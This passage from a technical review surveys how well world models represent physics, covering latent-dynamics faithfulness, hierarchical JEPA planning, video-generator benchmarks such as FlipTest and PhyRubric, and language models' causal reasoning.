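V-JEPA 2's internal activations contain some information about whether an event is physically possible. A linear probe on them separated possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for VideoMAEv2. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found similar accuracies, of roughly 55% to 68%, for several video encoders and generators. However, the predictor's error does not necessarily depend on this information.

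Hristov and colleagues ran a different check on three models that receive actions. They kept the observed outcome fixed and supplied the opposite action, and the error rose each time, so the models use the action. But changing the colours in the picture often raised the error more. For one model on the block-pushing task Push-T, the error rose by an average of 0.050 after a colour change and 0.003 after the opposite action, each measured against its own baseline.

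### Whether the error lies where the violation is

Most tests average the error over the whole picture and many frames. A model could then pass because of a difference in the background, or fail because errors in the background hid a correct response to a vanishing ball. Xu and Cai separate these cases by marking the first frame where the possible and impossible videos diverge and the patches that differ. They then compare the average error with the error in those patches.

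They examined 150 pairs with a small V-JEPA at an early stage of training on video from cameras worn by infants and young children:

| | Higher local error for the impossible video | No higher local error |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average error for the impossible video | 47 pairs | 19 pairs |
| No higher average error | 24 pairs | 60 pairs |

The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. Of the 66 pairs that the model passed by the usual measure, 19 had no extra error at the place where something impossible happened. However, this model did slightly worse than guessing by both measures, so we can infer little about better models from these disagreements. The measures agreed on about 89% of pairs both before and after training, so agreement alone is not evidence of physical knowledge.

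On continuity tests, the original V-JEPA's score rose from about 68% when measured by average error to 73% when measured by local error, which supports the claim that it responds to the violation itself. The score of a small model trained on children's video fell from about 80% to 54%, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture.

Local error can also be higher for the possible video than for the impossible one, as it was for three of four models in one example. Xu and Cai suggest that this happened because the possible video had a moving object where the violation occurs, and the impossible one did not, and motion is hard to predict. They have not tested this explanation. If it is right, local error is a poor measure of surprise at an object's disappearance, because empty background is easy to predict.

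### When latent dynamics are faithful

A planner has to predict the results of its own actions many steps ahead, before it observes any of them, so a model that only shows a high error after something strange has happened is not enough. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines when a latent model makes such predictions correctly.

Let s be the true state, a an action and f(s, a) the state that follows. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces from observations of s, and f̂ the model's prediction step. The model is faithful if two conditions hold:

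- f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action. Encoding the present and predicting the next latent state gives the same result as acting in the world and encoding what happens.
- If two states differ, so do their latent states. The encoder loses no information about the state.

Neither condition is enough on its own. A collapsed model that maps every state to the same latent state satisfies the first perfectly, and a camera recording can satisfy the second by preserving everything about a scene without predicting anything.

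To test the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start the model from a real observation, give it the actions that an agent took and let it run on its own predictions. After H steps, they compare the predicted latent state ẑ(H) with z(H), the latent state that the encoder infers from the real observations up to that point. Latent rollout consistency is

LRC(H) = R²( z(H), ẑ(H) )

It is 100% for a perfect prediction, 0% for one as good as always guessing the average latent state, and negative for anything worse. For the second condition, they train nonlinear probes to recover the true positions and velocities from the latent state.

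A simulation shows why they need both measurements. They gave a planner the exact state and a correct simulator, then added noise to the simulator's steps. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but rollout consistency and reward fell. A probe can therefore show that a model represents the present correctly without detecting that its predictions are wrong.

### High reward from poor rollouts

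Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of model. DreamerV3 continues Ha and Schmidhuber's approach of training a controller inside a model's predictions. It learns to reconstruct images and predict reward, and its latent state combines a recurrent memory with a random part. TD-MPC2 also learns from reward but does not reconstruct images. LeWorldModel (LeWM) is a joint-embedding model that learns to predict latent states without reward, and a separate planner uses its predictions.

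In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a pole upright and balance it. In CartPole, it has to do the same by moving only a cart to which the pole is attached. In Reacher, an arm with two links has to touch a target. These tasks are small, with full states of three, five and six numbers respectively. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained versions of each model on these numbers and on images, then tested the rollouts on 1,000 episodes of random actions.

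On CartPole, the results after ten steps were:

| Model | Rollout consistency from true state | Rollout consistency from images | Velocity error from true state | Velocity error from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

The position and velocity errors are percentages of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers. Across all three tasks, position errors were usually 0% to 7%, while velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22%. When the models ran from images on CartPole, their predictions drifted away from the real pole within 30 steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider équate these 30 steps to 0.6 seconds of simulated time in one part of the paper and 0.3 seconds in another.

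DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could nevertheless solve tasks even when their rollouts were poor. In the clearest case, a TD-MPC2 model that received one image and the true velocities had a rollout consistency of only 5% after 30 steps, yet it earned a reward of 865. That is nearly as much as the 878 earned by the version trained on the true state, which had a consistency of 83.4%.

An agent can do this because it doesn't have to predict 30 steps ahead without new observations. DreamerV3's controller chooses each action from a latent state that has just been updated with the latest observation. The parts of these agents that choose actions or estimate future reward may also have learned enough about the task to make up for a bad model. The theorem about agents with many goals does not rule this out, because each of these agents learned a single task.

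LeWM has no such fallback, because its planner depends on the predictions. It scored only 151 on CartPole when it learned from images, compared with 757 when it learned from the true state. Its consistency of 96.7% after ten steps was not enough, because swinging the pole up takes coordinated actions over more than 30 steps.

### What three simple tasks can support

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write in their abstract that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. LeWM was nearly an exception when given the true state instead of images, solving CartPole with a consistency of 99.9% after 30 steps and a velocity error below 1%. The claim fits the models that learned from images much better.

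The test data may also make DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 look worse than they would in states like those they trained on. Both trained on the states they reached while learning the task, whereas the test uses random actions meant to cover a wide range of states. LeWM had trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions and 1,000 from an expert. The test is legitimate, because a faithful model must work in every state, but it combines errors in familiar states with errors in unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole problem, because the same two designs scored above 95% after ten steps when they were given the true state.

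Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as controlled counterexamples, and one is enough to refute the idea that an agent's success implies a correct model. Three deterministic tasks cannot show how common the failure is, or whether larger models with more varied data share it. They argue that a model that fails on a pole and a cart is unlikely to do better in a kitchen, which is reasonable but still a guess.

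To look for causes, they also added the true velocities to the images, which raised TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% but didn't help DreamerV3. In another experiment, they replaced the images with the five numbers that describe the true state, scrambled reversibly so that no information was lost. With two or more layers of scrambling, LeWM no longer solved the task. So the models have trouble with velocity and also with recovering the state from a complicated encoding of it.

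### What a single frame cannot show

LeWM and similar models have particular trouble with velocity because, as *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, they learn to predict the representation of a single frame. If two states look the same but have opposite velocities, any encoder of single frames must represent them identically, however large the encoder is.

They tested the official LeWM networks on four tasks. Linear probes recovered positions with an R² of about 0.95 but did no better than chance on velocities, even with three consecutive frames. But Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recovered CartPole velocities from three frames with an error of about 10%, using nonlinear probes and networks they had trained themselves. With one frame, the error was about 130%, so both groups agree that a single frame is not enough.

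The second test used a version of Push-T in which blocks keep sliding. Two blocks that start at the same position with opposite velocities end up more than 230 pixels apart after six seconds, but LeWM's predictions for them differed by less than 1% of that distance. A goal image doesn't capture velocity either, so it is the same for a cart that stops at the goal and one that passes through it at speed.

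The proposed remedy is to divide the latent state into one part that describes the current frame and another that describes changes between recent frames, and to train the model to predict both. On a task that required stopping at a goal, this reduced the final distance from the goal by 55% for a pendulum and 64% for a cart and pole. It also lets people inspect position and motion separately, whereas a recurrent memory mixes them.

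### Planning in coarser steps

Long rollouts accumulate errors even when the model gets velocity right. One response is to take fewer, longer steps. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), from AMI Labs and three research institutions, stacks several joint-embedding models. The lowest level is LeWM. Each higher level has its own latent space and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below.

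Planning starts at the highest level, which searches for a coarse plan that would bring its latent state close to that of a goal image. The first state in this plan becomes a subgoal for the level below, and so on down to the lowest level, which chooses the actual movements. The agent carries out a few of them, observes the result and plans again.

In Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. LeWM alone succeeded in 18% of attempts. Success rose to 39% with two planning levels and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. The three-level planner also needed less computation than the single-level one. Science and Technology Daily cites only the rise from 18% to 73%.

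The levels learned to represent different things. Probes could recover the robot's position at every level, but its leg movements became harder to recover at higher levels. The encoders drop leg movements because they change quickly and are hard to predict far ahead. In two object-handling tasks, the fast and slow parts of the scene changed at more similar speeds, and the levels showed little of this difference.

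Zhang and colleagues also tried to isolate what caused the improvement. When they planned with only the lowest level but measured the distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space, the three-level model succeeded in at most 22% of attempts. Another design, with several timescales but a single latent space, did a little over half as well as H-JEPA. The gain in the maze seems to depend on both subgoals and more abstract representations.

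Results also depend heavily on the planner, so a success rate, like a reward, measures the whole system and not just its world model. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reran three-level H-JEPA models on the maze and obtained success rates of 68% and 75% in two versions of the test. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) obtained 59% with gradient-based planning and 81% with the same frozen models and a different planner.

H-JEPA does not always benefit from more levels. On Push-T, three levels did much worse than two, probably because the recordings are short and the deeper model could use only 58% of the steps available to LeWM. Extra levels did moderately improve performance at picking up and placing a cube. Garrido and colleagues had suggested that a hierarchical JEPA might be needed to learn how objects interact, and the evidence for this is mixed so far.

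When trained on real video from DROID, a collection of recordings of robot arms, both LeWM and H-JEPA learned to represent the room but not the arm. The room, lighting and objects differ between episodes, but the room stays the same within an episode, which makes it the easiest thing to predict. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to infer the action from two consecutive latent states, which it can't do without representing the arm. With this change, adding a second level brought the arm's planned paths closer to those of human operators. Zhang and colleagues compared the paths offline and have not yet tested H-JEPA on a physical robot.

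The upper levels in the maze are not faithful by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's definition, because they deliberately discard part of the state. Discarding it makes sense for choosing a route, since a leg's current position has little effect on which corridor to take. But fast events can also have lasting effects. A cup can slip from a robot's gripper in a fraction of a second, and the robot then has to change its plan for the next minute.

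## Video generators when a small change decides the outcome

A latent predictor that has learned to ignore fast events can leave out a slipping cup, but a video generator has to show the cup in every frame, either in the gripper or falling, so viewers can see which outcome it predicts. Most generators start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt and often an opening image, until a clear clip remains.

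The argument for treating video generators as world models is that they can do many things without special training. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) gave visual tasks to Google DeepMind's Veo 3 and looked for the solutions in its eight-second clips. A language model rewrites each prompt before Veo 3 receives it, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model probably supplied some of the solutions. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested nine generators on 27 visual tasks, including mazes and knots, and the best scored 51.0 out of 100. They also found that a generator tends to settle on a solution in its early steps and then refine it, even when the solution is wrong.

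Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page calls the company's latest interactive generator its "most realistic and interactive world model yet". According to The Indian Express's *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, the company announced it on 27 October 2026 and says it accurately simulates collisions and aerodynamics. Users can change the weather or add characters by typing, and a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. Gemini language models plan the steps and check the frames that Genie generates.

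An older experiment by Kang and colleagues (2024), *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, gives a reason for doubt. They trained generators on simulated videos of simple shapes moving and colliding. The generators did well within the range of their training data but failed outside it, where they copied the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, ahead of size, speed and shape. Today's generators are much larger and are trained on far more varied video, so they may not work this way. Researchers can test for copying with two scenes that look almost the same but have opposite outcomes. Both scenes have the same closest training example, so a generator that copies would give them the same future.

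### Two nearly identical frames with opposite futures

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlipTest, a benchmark built from such scenes. In one, a 20 cm cube rests near the edge of a desk. It stays if its centre is 2.9 cm inside the edge and falls if its centre is 2.9 cm past it. Each scene has a margin m, which measures how far the scene is past the tipping point, and the event happens exactly when m is above zero. A minimal pair consists of two frames that have margins −δ and +δ but are otherwise the same, including the camera position.

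A video model receives one frame and a prompt that names both possible outcomes without indicating which is correct. This task is harder than the violation-of-expectation tests, which give a model both finished videos to compare.

FlipTest has 25 tasks and 1,680 frames. Ten tasks come from a physics simulator and include a ball resting on a pipe, a row of dominoes and a seesaw. The other 15 use realistic images of everyday events, such as ring toss and pouring water. The frames are divided among three increasingly strict tests, with 600 in minimal pairs, 600 in control groups and 480 in sweeps.

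A model gets credit for a pair only if it shows the correct outcome for both frames. A model that guessed at random would be right on half the frames and 25% of the pairs (1/2 × 1/2). A model that always made the box fall would also be right on half the frames, but it would solve 0% of the pairs, because the box stays in one frame of each pair.

Luo and colleagues tested 11 video models. The best, Google DeepMind's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. No model did better than 5.3% on the simulated pairs. The published counts for each model add up as follows, with 1,650 attempts at each kind of pair:

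| Result, all 11 models together | Simulated pairs | Realistic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome for both frames | 60 | 307 |
| Same outcome for both frames | 857 | 912 |
| Two different outcomes, but wrong | 42 | 55 |
| No clear verdict | 691 | 376 |

Among the attempts with a clear verdict, the models generated the same outcome for both frames in 89% of simulated pairs and 72% of realistic ones. They score below chance because they ignore the difference between the frames, and rarely because they swap the two outcomes. When they generated different outcomes for a realistic pair, they were right 307 times out of 362 (85%), so they respond to something relevant in those images. For simulated pairs, they were right 60 times out of 102 (59%), not much better than chance.

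Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to familiar cues in realistic images, such as a ring that is clearly wider than its post. The look of the simulated scenes may also contribute, since He and colleagues found that generators fail more often on abstract-looking pictures than on realistic versions of the same task.

Neither size nor specialised training helped much. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, a model designed for robots and other physical systems, averaged 13.7%, compared with 10.7% for its smaller version. Wan2.2, a general-purpose generator, averaged 14.0%, as did a version of it with extra training in reasoning.

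### Controls and sweeps

A model could pass some pairs by changing its prediction whenever anything in the picture moves. The control groups expose this. Each group has four frames with margins of −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ, so the object moves by the same amount at each step, but only the middle step crosses the tipping point. Selective sensitivity is the difference between two rates:

selective sensitivity = (share of middle steps where the prediction changes) − (share of outer steps where it changes)

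The score is zero for a model that never changes its prediction and for one that changes it at random. All 11 video models scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and none of these scores was reliably different from zero. For comparison, Luo and colleagues showed the same frames to Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model, which takes an image and answers in words. It changed its answer on 61% of middle steps and 15% of outer ones, for a score of +0.46.

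The sweeps cover four simulated tasks in finer detail. Each scene has 30 frames that run from one side of the tipping point to the other, and the event should happen in every frame after that point and in none before it. For three video models and an image generator, the event was at most six percentage points more common after the tipping point than before it. Each tended to draw the same outcome throughout a task, whatever the margin. For two vision-language models, the differences were 62 and 58 points, though both began predicting the event before the tipping point.

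### Where the answer gets lost

To pass, a video model has to read the state of the scene from the image, work out what will happen, and draw it. Luo and colleagues tested the drawing separately by stating the correct outcome in the prompt, for example that the box tips over the edge and falls to the floor, instead of naming both outcomes. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 then solved 73.7% of pairs, up from 18.3%, and every other model improved too. One AI judge scored these videos, whereas two had to agree in the main test. This difference cannot explain the jump, because with one judge Gemini's original score on realistic pairs would have risen only from 31.3% to 34.7%.

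So the models can generate most of these futures but fail to predict which one follows from the frame. Generation is a smaller problem, though the best model got more than a quarter of pairs wrong even when given the answer.

Luo and colleagues then gave the frames to Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model, and had it answer in three ways:

| Method | Realistic pairs solved | Sweep frames correct |
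|---|---|---|
| Answer directly from the image | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| Write code to measure the image, then answer | 93.3% | over 99% |
| Measure the image, then rebuild the scene in a physics engine | over 91% | about 98% |

The best video model solved 31.3% of the same realistic pairs. Only 38% of direct answers were correct at the steps closest to the tipping point. Measuring lengths and positions fixed nearly all of these errors. The three sweep frames that the coding agent got wrong were all seesaws so close to level that it called them balanced. It took 11.5 minutes per frame on average, most of it spent getting the measurements from pixels.

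The physics engine barely improved the agent's predictions. Before running each simulation, the agent recorded a prediction based on its measurements alone. The simulation changed that prediction in 4 of 761 cases, improving it in three and worsening it in one.

These comparisons show that a single frame contains the information needed to answer, but not that a video model could never learn to use it, since Gemini 4 Argon is a different kind of system and the agent had much more time. Luo and colleagues conclude that physics is the easy part once the state is known. This is nearly true by design in FlipTest, because each task depends on one main quantity, such as whether the ball is wider than the pipe. The physics would be harder to simulate in a kitchen where a dropped pan hits a stack of plates. Luo and colleagues propose a division of labour in which an agent measures the scene, a simulator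 predicts the motion when needed, and the video model only draws it.

### How far the result reaches

Each model generated only one video per frame. If a model assigns a 70% probability to a fall, one video cannot show that, and the model could fail a pair by chance. However, even a modest shift in probability would show up across the 480 sweep frames, and almost no shift appeared.

The two judges were also Gemini models. They agreed on 85.8% of the 6,600 videos, and one of them matched human labels on 79% of a sample of 600. Luo and colleagues counted a pair as a failure when the judges disagreed or found a video unclear, which happened in 42% of the simulated attempts and 23% of the realistic ones. But excluding those attempts raises the share of solved pairs only to 6% and 24% for all 11 models combined.

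Luo and colleagues use the label "real" loosely for the 15 everyday tasks. Only 59 of the 300 images come from footage that they filmed. The other 241 are edited photographs or synthetic stills, so nobody observed what happened next. Luo and colleagues instead chose edits that determine the outcome, such as sliding a book past the edge of a desk.

Video models fail even when the difference between two frames is easy to see. In the widest box pair, just over a quarter of the box hangs over the edge in one frame and nearly three-quarters in the other. No video model solved this pair or any of the other 14 box pairs, even though the prompt mentions that the outcome depends on how far the box overhangs. Some other differences may be too fine to matter in everyday life, such as the 2.5 mm between the ball's radius and the pipe's in the tightest pipe pair. But poor precision would only blur the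 tipping point, and the sweeps were flat all the way to their extremes, which suggests that the models barely respond to the tipping point.

### Changing one condition in words

In FlipTest, a model has to find the decisive detail in the picture. A planner usually has an easier task, because it is comparing its own possible actions and so knows what it is changing. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this easier case with 319 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair start from the same frame of real driving or robot-arm footage and differ in one physical condition, such as whether a car brakes gently or hard. Neither prompt states the consequence.

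An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the two videos showed different actions, whether they diverged in a physically sensible way, whether the background stayed the same, and whether their outcomes differed in the correct way. It agreed with human labels on 82% of decisions, about as often as people agreed with each other. The best of nine models, Grok Imagine, averaged 51.7% over the four checks, including the one for a steady background, and passed 45.1% of pairs on the final outcome alone.

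Success depended on which condition changed:

| Condition | Pairs with the correct difference in outcome |
|---|---|
| Force or degree of the action | 40.4% |
| Where the action is applied | 30.9% |
| Material or medium | 23.9% |
| Position of obstacles | 15.5% |
| Order and timing of actions | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | 14.2% |

Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond to changes that have a dramatic visible effect rather than to the underlying physics. For instance, models succeeded on only 7.4% of the pairs that varied an object's mass, and a light cup can look just like a heavy one in the opening frame. This is a problem for anyone using the models to plan around ice, because they make little use of the changed condition even when the prompt states it.

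Cai and colleagues stress that two videos can each look right but fail to differ as they should. Their figures suggest that most failures instead involve at least one video that is already faulty, for example because the car never braked as instructed. In 314 cases where both videos passed every individual check, the outcomes failed to differ correctly only 8.3% of the time. These failures matter more to a planner, however, because checking each video separately does not reveal them.

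### Unfamiliar uses of familiar things

If generators rely on close training examples, they should also do worse on scenes that have few of them. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 80 tool-use tasks. Each task has its usual tool, two unusual tools that would work, such as a coin for turning a screw, and two that would not, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot. Half of the prompts leave the model to predict the outcome, and the other half describe it.

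Human raters gave these scores for how correctly the tool and object interacted:

| Model and prompt | Usual tool | Unusual tool | Impossible tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, outcome left open | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Sora 2, outcome described | 70% | 46% | 47% |
| Veo 3.1, outcome left open | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| Veo 3.1, outcome described | 79% | 45% | 44% |

Describing the outcome made almost no difference here, but it changed the results greatly in FlipTest. The likely reason is that both outcomes in a FlipTest pair are ordinary. Generators have been trained on many videos of boxes falling and boxes staying put, so they can usually draw whichever outcome is described. Few videos show a sponge failing to cut a carrot, and Li and colleagues report that models often generate the familiar result, in which the sponge cuts the carrot.

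Part of the drop has little to do with physics, because a model can fail by showing the wrong tool, such as a knife instead of the sponge. The raters also scored whether each video contained the right tool and setting, and Sora 2's score fell from 83% with usual tools to 48% with impossible ones.

### Videos that never show the event

A generator can also avoid mistakes by showing very little. Suppose the prompt says that someone flips a switch and a lamp turns on, but the video shows only a lamp standing on a desk for five seconds. Nothing in the video breaks a physical law, so a judge who rates only its plausibility will give it a high score.

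In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 245 captions, each describing a cause and its visible result, and a checklist for each caption before seeing any video. If a video never shows the event, the items about its physics count as "not shown" rather than as passes. People then checked every verdict on 2,433 videos from ten generators.

A quarter of the videos never showed the event. The share was 5.7% for ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and 8.6% for Veo 3.1, but between 20.0% and 44.5% for the eight open models. One small Cosmos model would rank second for physics if these videos counted as plausible, but it ranked eighth by the share of videos that were both faithful to the caption and physically plausible.

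Chen and colleagues regard avoidance as a failure of physical common sense, because the caption already gives the result. It could equally be a failure to follow instructions, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

By the same combined measure, Seedance 2.5 succeeded on 44.2% of its videos, Veo 3.1 on 36.2%, and the best open model on 14.9%. Only 22.8% of videos showed the whole event, but 74.1% of those were physically plausible, a higher rate than the combined scores suggest. The videos that showed the whole event may well be the ones with the most familiar events. The generators did best on optics, such as shadows and reflections, and usually worst on heat and on the visible effects of sound.

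On this kind of test, newer video generators have improved more at drawing plausible events than at making those events depend on the conditions. Between Seedance 1.5 and Seedance 2.0, the share of individual videos that passed Cai and colleagues' physics check rose from 58.6% to 74.0%, while the share of pairs that diverged in a physically sensible way rose only from 20.7% to 28.8%.

The remaining errors are often basic. In Chen and colleagues' videos, the most common violation was a missing consequence, where someone presses a button and nothing happens, or the light is already on. The next most common was an object that appeared, vanished, jumped or duplicated itself. Even infants expect objects to persist and move continuously, and these errors break those expectations.

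### What happens while the camera looks away

Persistence is harder to maintain when an object is out of view, because a video model's only record of the world may be the frames it has generated. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) asked generators to start a process, such as water filling a glass, and then hide it by placing cardboard in front of the camera, turning off the lights, or turning the camera away and back. The water should keep rising while the glass is hidden.

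The success rates cover only videos in which the process started and was actually hidden from view. Veo 3 succeeded in 8.7% of these videos and Sora 2 Pro in 8.1%. Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4, never succeeded. The models can show many of these processes advancing when nothing blocks the view. In a comparison averaged over Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process advanced in 84.6% of videos when it stayed in view and in 17.4% when something interrupted the view.

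Models that let users steer the camera tended to freeze the scene as the camera turned. When something did move, the camera often didn't follow the user's steering. In one example, a user kept steering right while a rocket took off, but the camera followed the rocket. Ma and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because much of the footage with complicated camera movements comes from renderings of static scenes.

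Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, found the same pattern in 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one scene, a cat is supposed to jump onto a bed while the camera is turned away. When the camera returns, the cat is often still on the floor, because the model resumes the event from the moment the camera turned away. Many models also kept the cat in view, which made the test impossible. Only 2,073 of the videos showed something clearly leaving the picture and coming back.

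Models that store a three-dimensional record of the scene can bring a hidden object back more often. Gen3C, one such model, did so in 73% of its videos, but it was no better than many others at bringing the object back in the right condition. A stored record contains only what the camera saw, so it cannot supply a change that happened later. Wan's score for an object's condition on its return fell slightly with model size, from 0.66 at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 at 14 billion. These scores average an AI judge's confidence over a list of questions, so 0.62 does not mean that 62% of objects came back correctly.

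The video generators had more trouble with changes that leave an object in place, such as folding or tipping over, than with changes of position. Adding a memory doesn't necessarily solve this. Ma and colleagues tested VMem, which has a memory module, and found that it recalled the opening frame quite accurately. This helps with objects that stay the same, such as a sofa, but not with a burning match, which should be shorter when the camera returns.

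Genie 4 appeared after both studies. Google DeepMind says Gemini models help keep Genie 4's simulations coherent and continuous. In principle, a language model that plans events could keep track of the match while Genie draws another part of the room.

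## Language models on causal questions and unfamiliar rules

A language model could keep track of a burning match only if it had learned how matches burn, and most of that learning would come from text. Text is an unusual source of data about causes because it includes people's conclusions. To infer that air gets colder higher up, someone would have to compare temperatures at many altitudes, but an encyclopedia states it in a sentence. Some researchers hold that a model can only repeat such sentences, while others hold that text also shows how people find out about causes, and that a model can learn to do the same.

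### Causal statements as data

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out that text contains causal assumptions as well as observations. A model might therefore learn what interventions do from text, even though the causal hierarchy theorem seems to rule this out.

Their example comes from Messerli, who reported in 2012 that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. Wealth probably explains both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate half the time and, independently, wins many prizes half the time, while a poor country does neither. All the chocolate-eating countries are therefore rich, so half of them win many prizes, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the share that win many prizes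 at a quarter. Figures for chocolate and prizes alone don't show this, but anyone who has read that wealth causes both can work it out without an experiment.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the answer and repeating it reduced the training error. This would explain why models get some causal questions right and others wrong, since people also write down false statements. Proving the conjecture would mean tracing the relevant statements in the training data, which they consider nearly infeasible, so they tested only whether models answer correctly. Right and wrong answers about altitude both fit the conjecture, so questions are informative only if they are about systems that no text describes.

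### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

Text also describes how people found things out, including which variable they changed and what happened next. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a learner could learn this method from records alone and apply it to a new system. They quote and dispute an earlier statement of the parrot argument, which held that nobody should expect language models to generalise about causes.

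They argue that the task has two parts. The learner first needs a routine of experiments that is sure to reveal the causal structure, such as setting every variable once. It can learn this routine by imitation alone because the sequence of actions is fixed. It then needs to use the results to reach a goal. By that point it has seen everything it needs to know about the new system, so in principle it can act well.

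One experiment used five variables, A to E, and a new random causal graph in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the others, and then chose the action that would raise a named variable the most. A network learned only by imitating the expert's actions. D never affected E in training, even indirectly, but in the hardest test episodes D was the best variable to set to raise E. The network still earned close to the best possible reward.

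The network's choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched four cruder rules that could also have earned some of that reward. One of these rules was to repeat whichever earlier action had left E highest, and two others relied on correlations. In a second test, with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to set each of those once and leave the rest alone, even for groups of five that it had never seen experiments on.

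These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network learned its method in training but got its evidence about the new system from its own interventions. Lampinen and colleagues found that observing the new system could not replace intervening on it. The tests also left out a hard part of most real investigations, because the network was given variables that were already defined and could set each one directly.

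The evidence from an actual language model is more limited. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, could apply a strategy for experimenting to new cases. But its prompt included a few worked examples with explanations, so it did not have to recall the strategy from its training text.

Both views predict that a model will answer well about systems that people have described correctly, and neither predicts that it can work out a new system just by watching. Their predictions differ when the model can act on the new system. A model that can only repeat causal facts should do badly there, because no text contains the answer, while one that has learned how to experiment should improve as it acts.

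### Questions about things that do not exist

A simpler way to separate recall from inference is to ask about invented things. Zečević and colleagues asked models whether quab causes wahrg, given that quab causes blaong and blaong causes wahrg. They made up these words, so a model cannot have read the answer and has to infer it from the premises. They also asked about real causal chains, such as rising temperatures melting the poles and so raising the sea level. In some versions they replaced one item with "people walking faster", so the premises clashed with what a model would have read.

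On the six questions that used only invented words, OpenAI's GPT-3 got none right and its successor GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 made two mistakes on the other nine questions, which all used at least some real terms. Zečević and colleagues blame such mistakes on the model's use of outside knowledge. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4 kept to the stated premises and answered all 15 questions correctly.

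Six questions is a very small sample, and some of GPT-4's other results are suspect. It correctly answered all 20 questions about chains of letters ("A causes B, B causes C"), compared with GPT-3's nine, but an earlier version of the research was public by the time OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the model may have been trained on it. Always answering "yes" would also have scored 75% on those questions. However, GPT-4 was no better than its predecessors at recalling the causal graphs of known systems, which a causal parrot should have found easier than the chains.

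Taken literally, the conjecture is contradicted by the quabs example. A defender could reply that GPT-4 repeated a form of argument, "X causes Y and Y causes Z", that appears countless times in text. But that form applies to systems that nobody has described, so a defender who makes this reply concedes most of what the conjecture was meant to rule out.

The chocolate example becomes harder if wealth, chocolate and prizes are renamed quab, blaong and wahrg, the probabilities stay the same, and the question is how likely wahrg is if somebody forces blaong to occur. A model that gives the correct answer, a quarter, has used the graph, because it cannot have recalled the number from text about invented words. An answer of a half comes from confusing observing blaong with forcing it.

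### Discovering rules without a goal

An agent in a new place usually has no premises to reason from and has to find the causes itself. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a test for this called WorldTest. The agent first explores an environment for as long as it likes, with no score and no goal, and can reset it at any time. It then faces a task in an altered version of the environment. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles, with three tasks for each:

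- Filling in: the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- Spotting a change: one rule changes partway through, and the agent has to say when.
- Planning: the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

Asking three different questions about each world makes it harder to succeed with a trick that suits only one.

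Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They tested five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one attempt each. People did better in every environment and on every type of task. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts. Warrier and colleagues chose this figure because many participants made little effort.

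How people explored is more informative than the size of the gap. A reset lets an agent repeat a sequence of actions from the same starting point with one change, much as Resani and Shi did by saving a simulator's state. People used resets in every environment, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet used none in 31 of the 43. People also tended to repeat similar actions before and after a reset. Their overlap averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with averages of 0.19 to 0.36 for the models.

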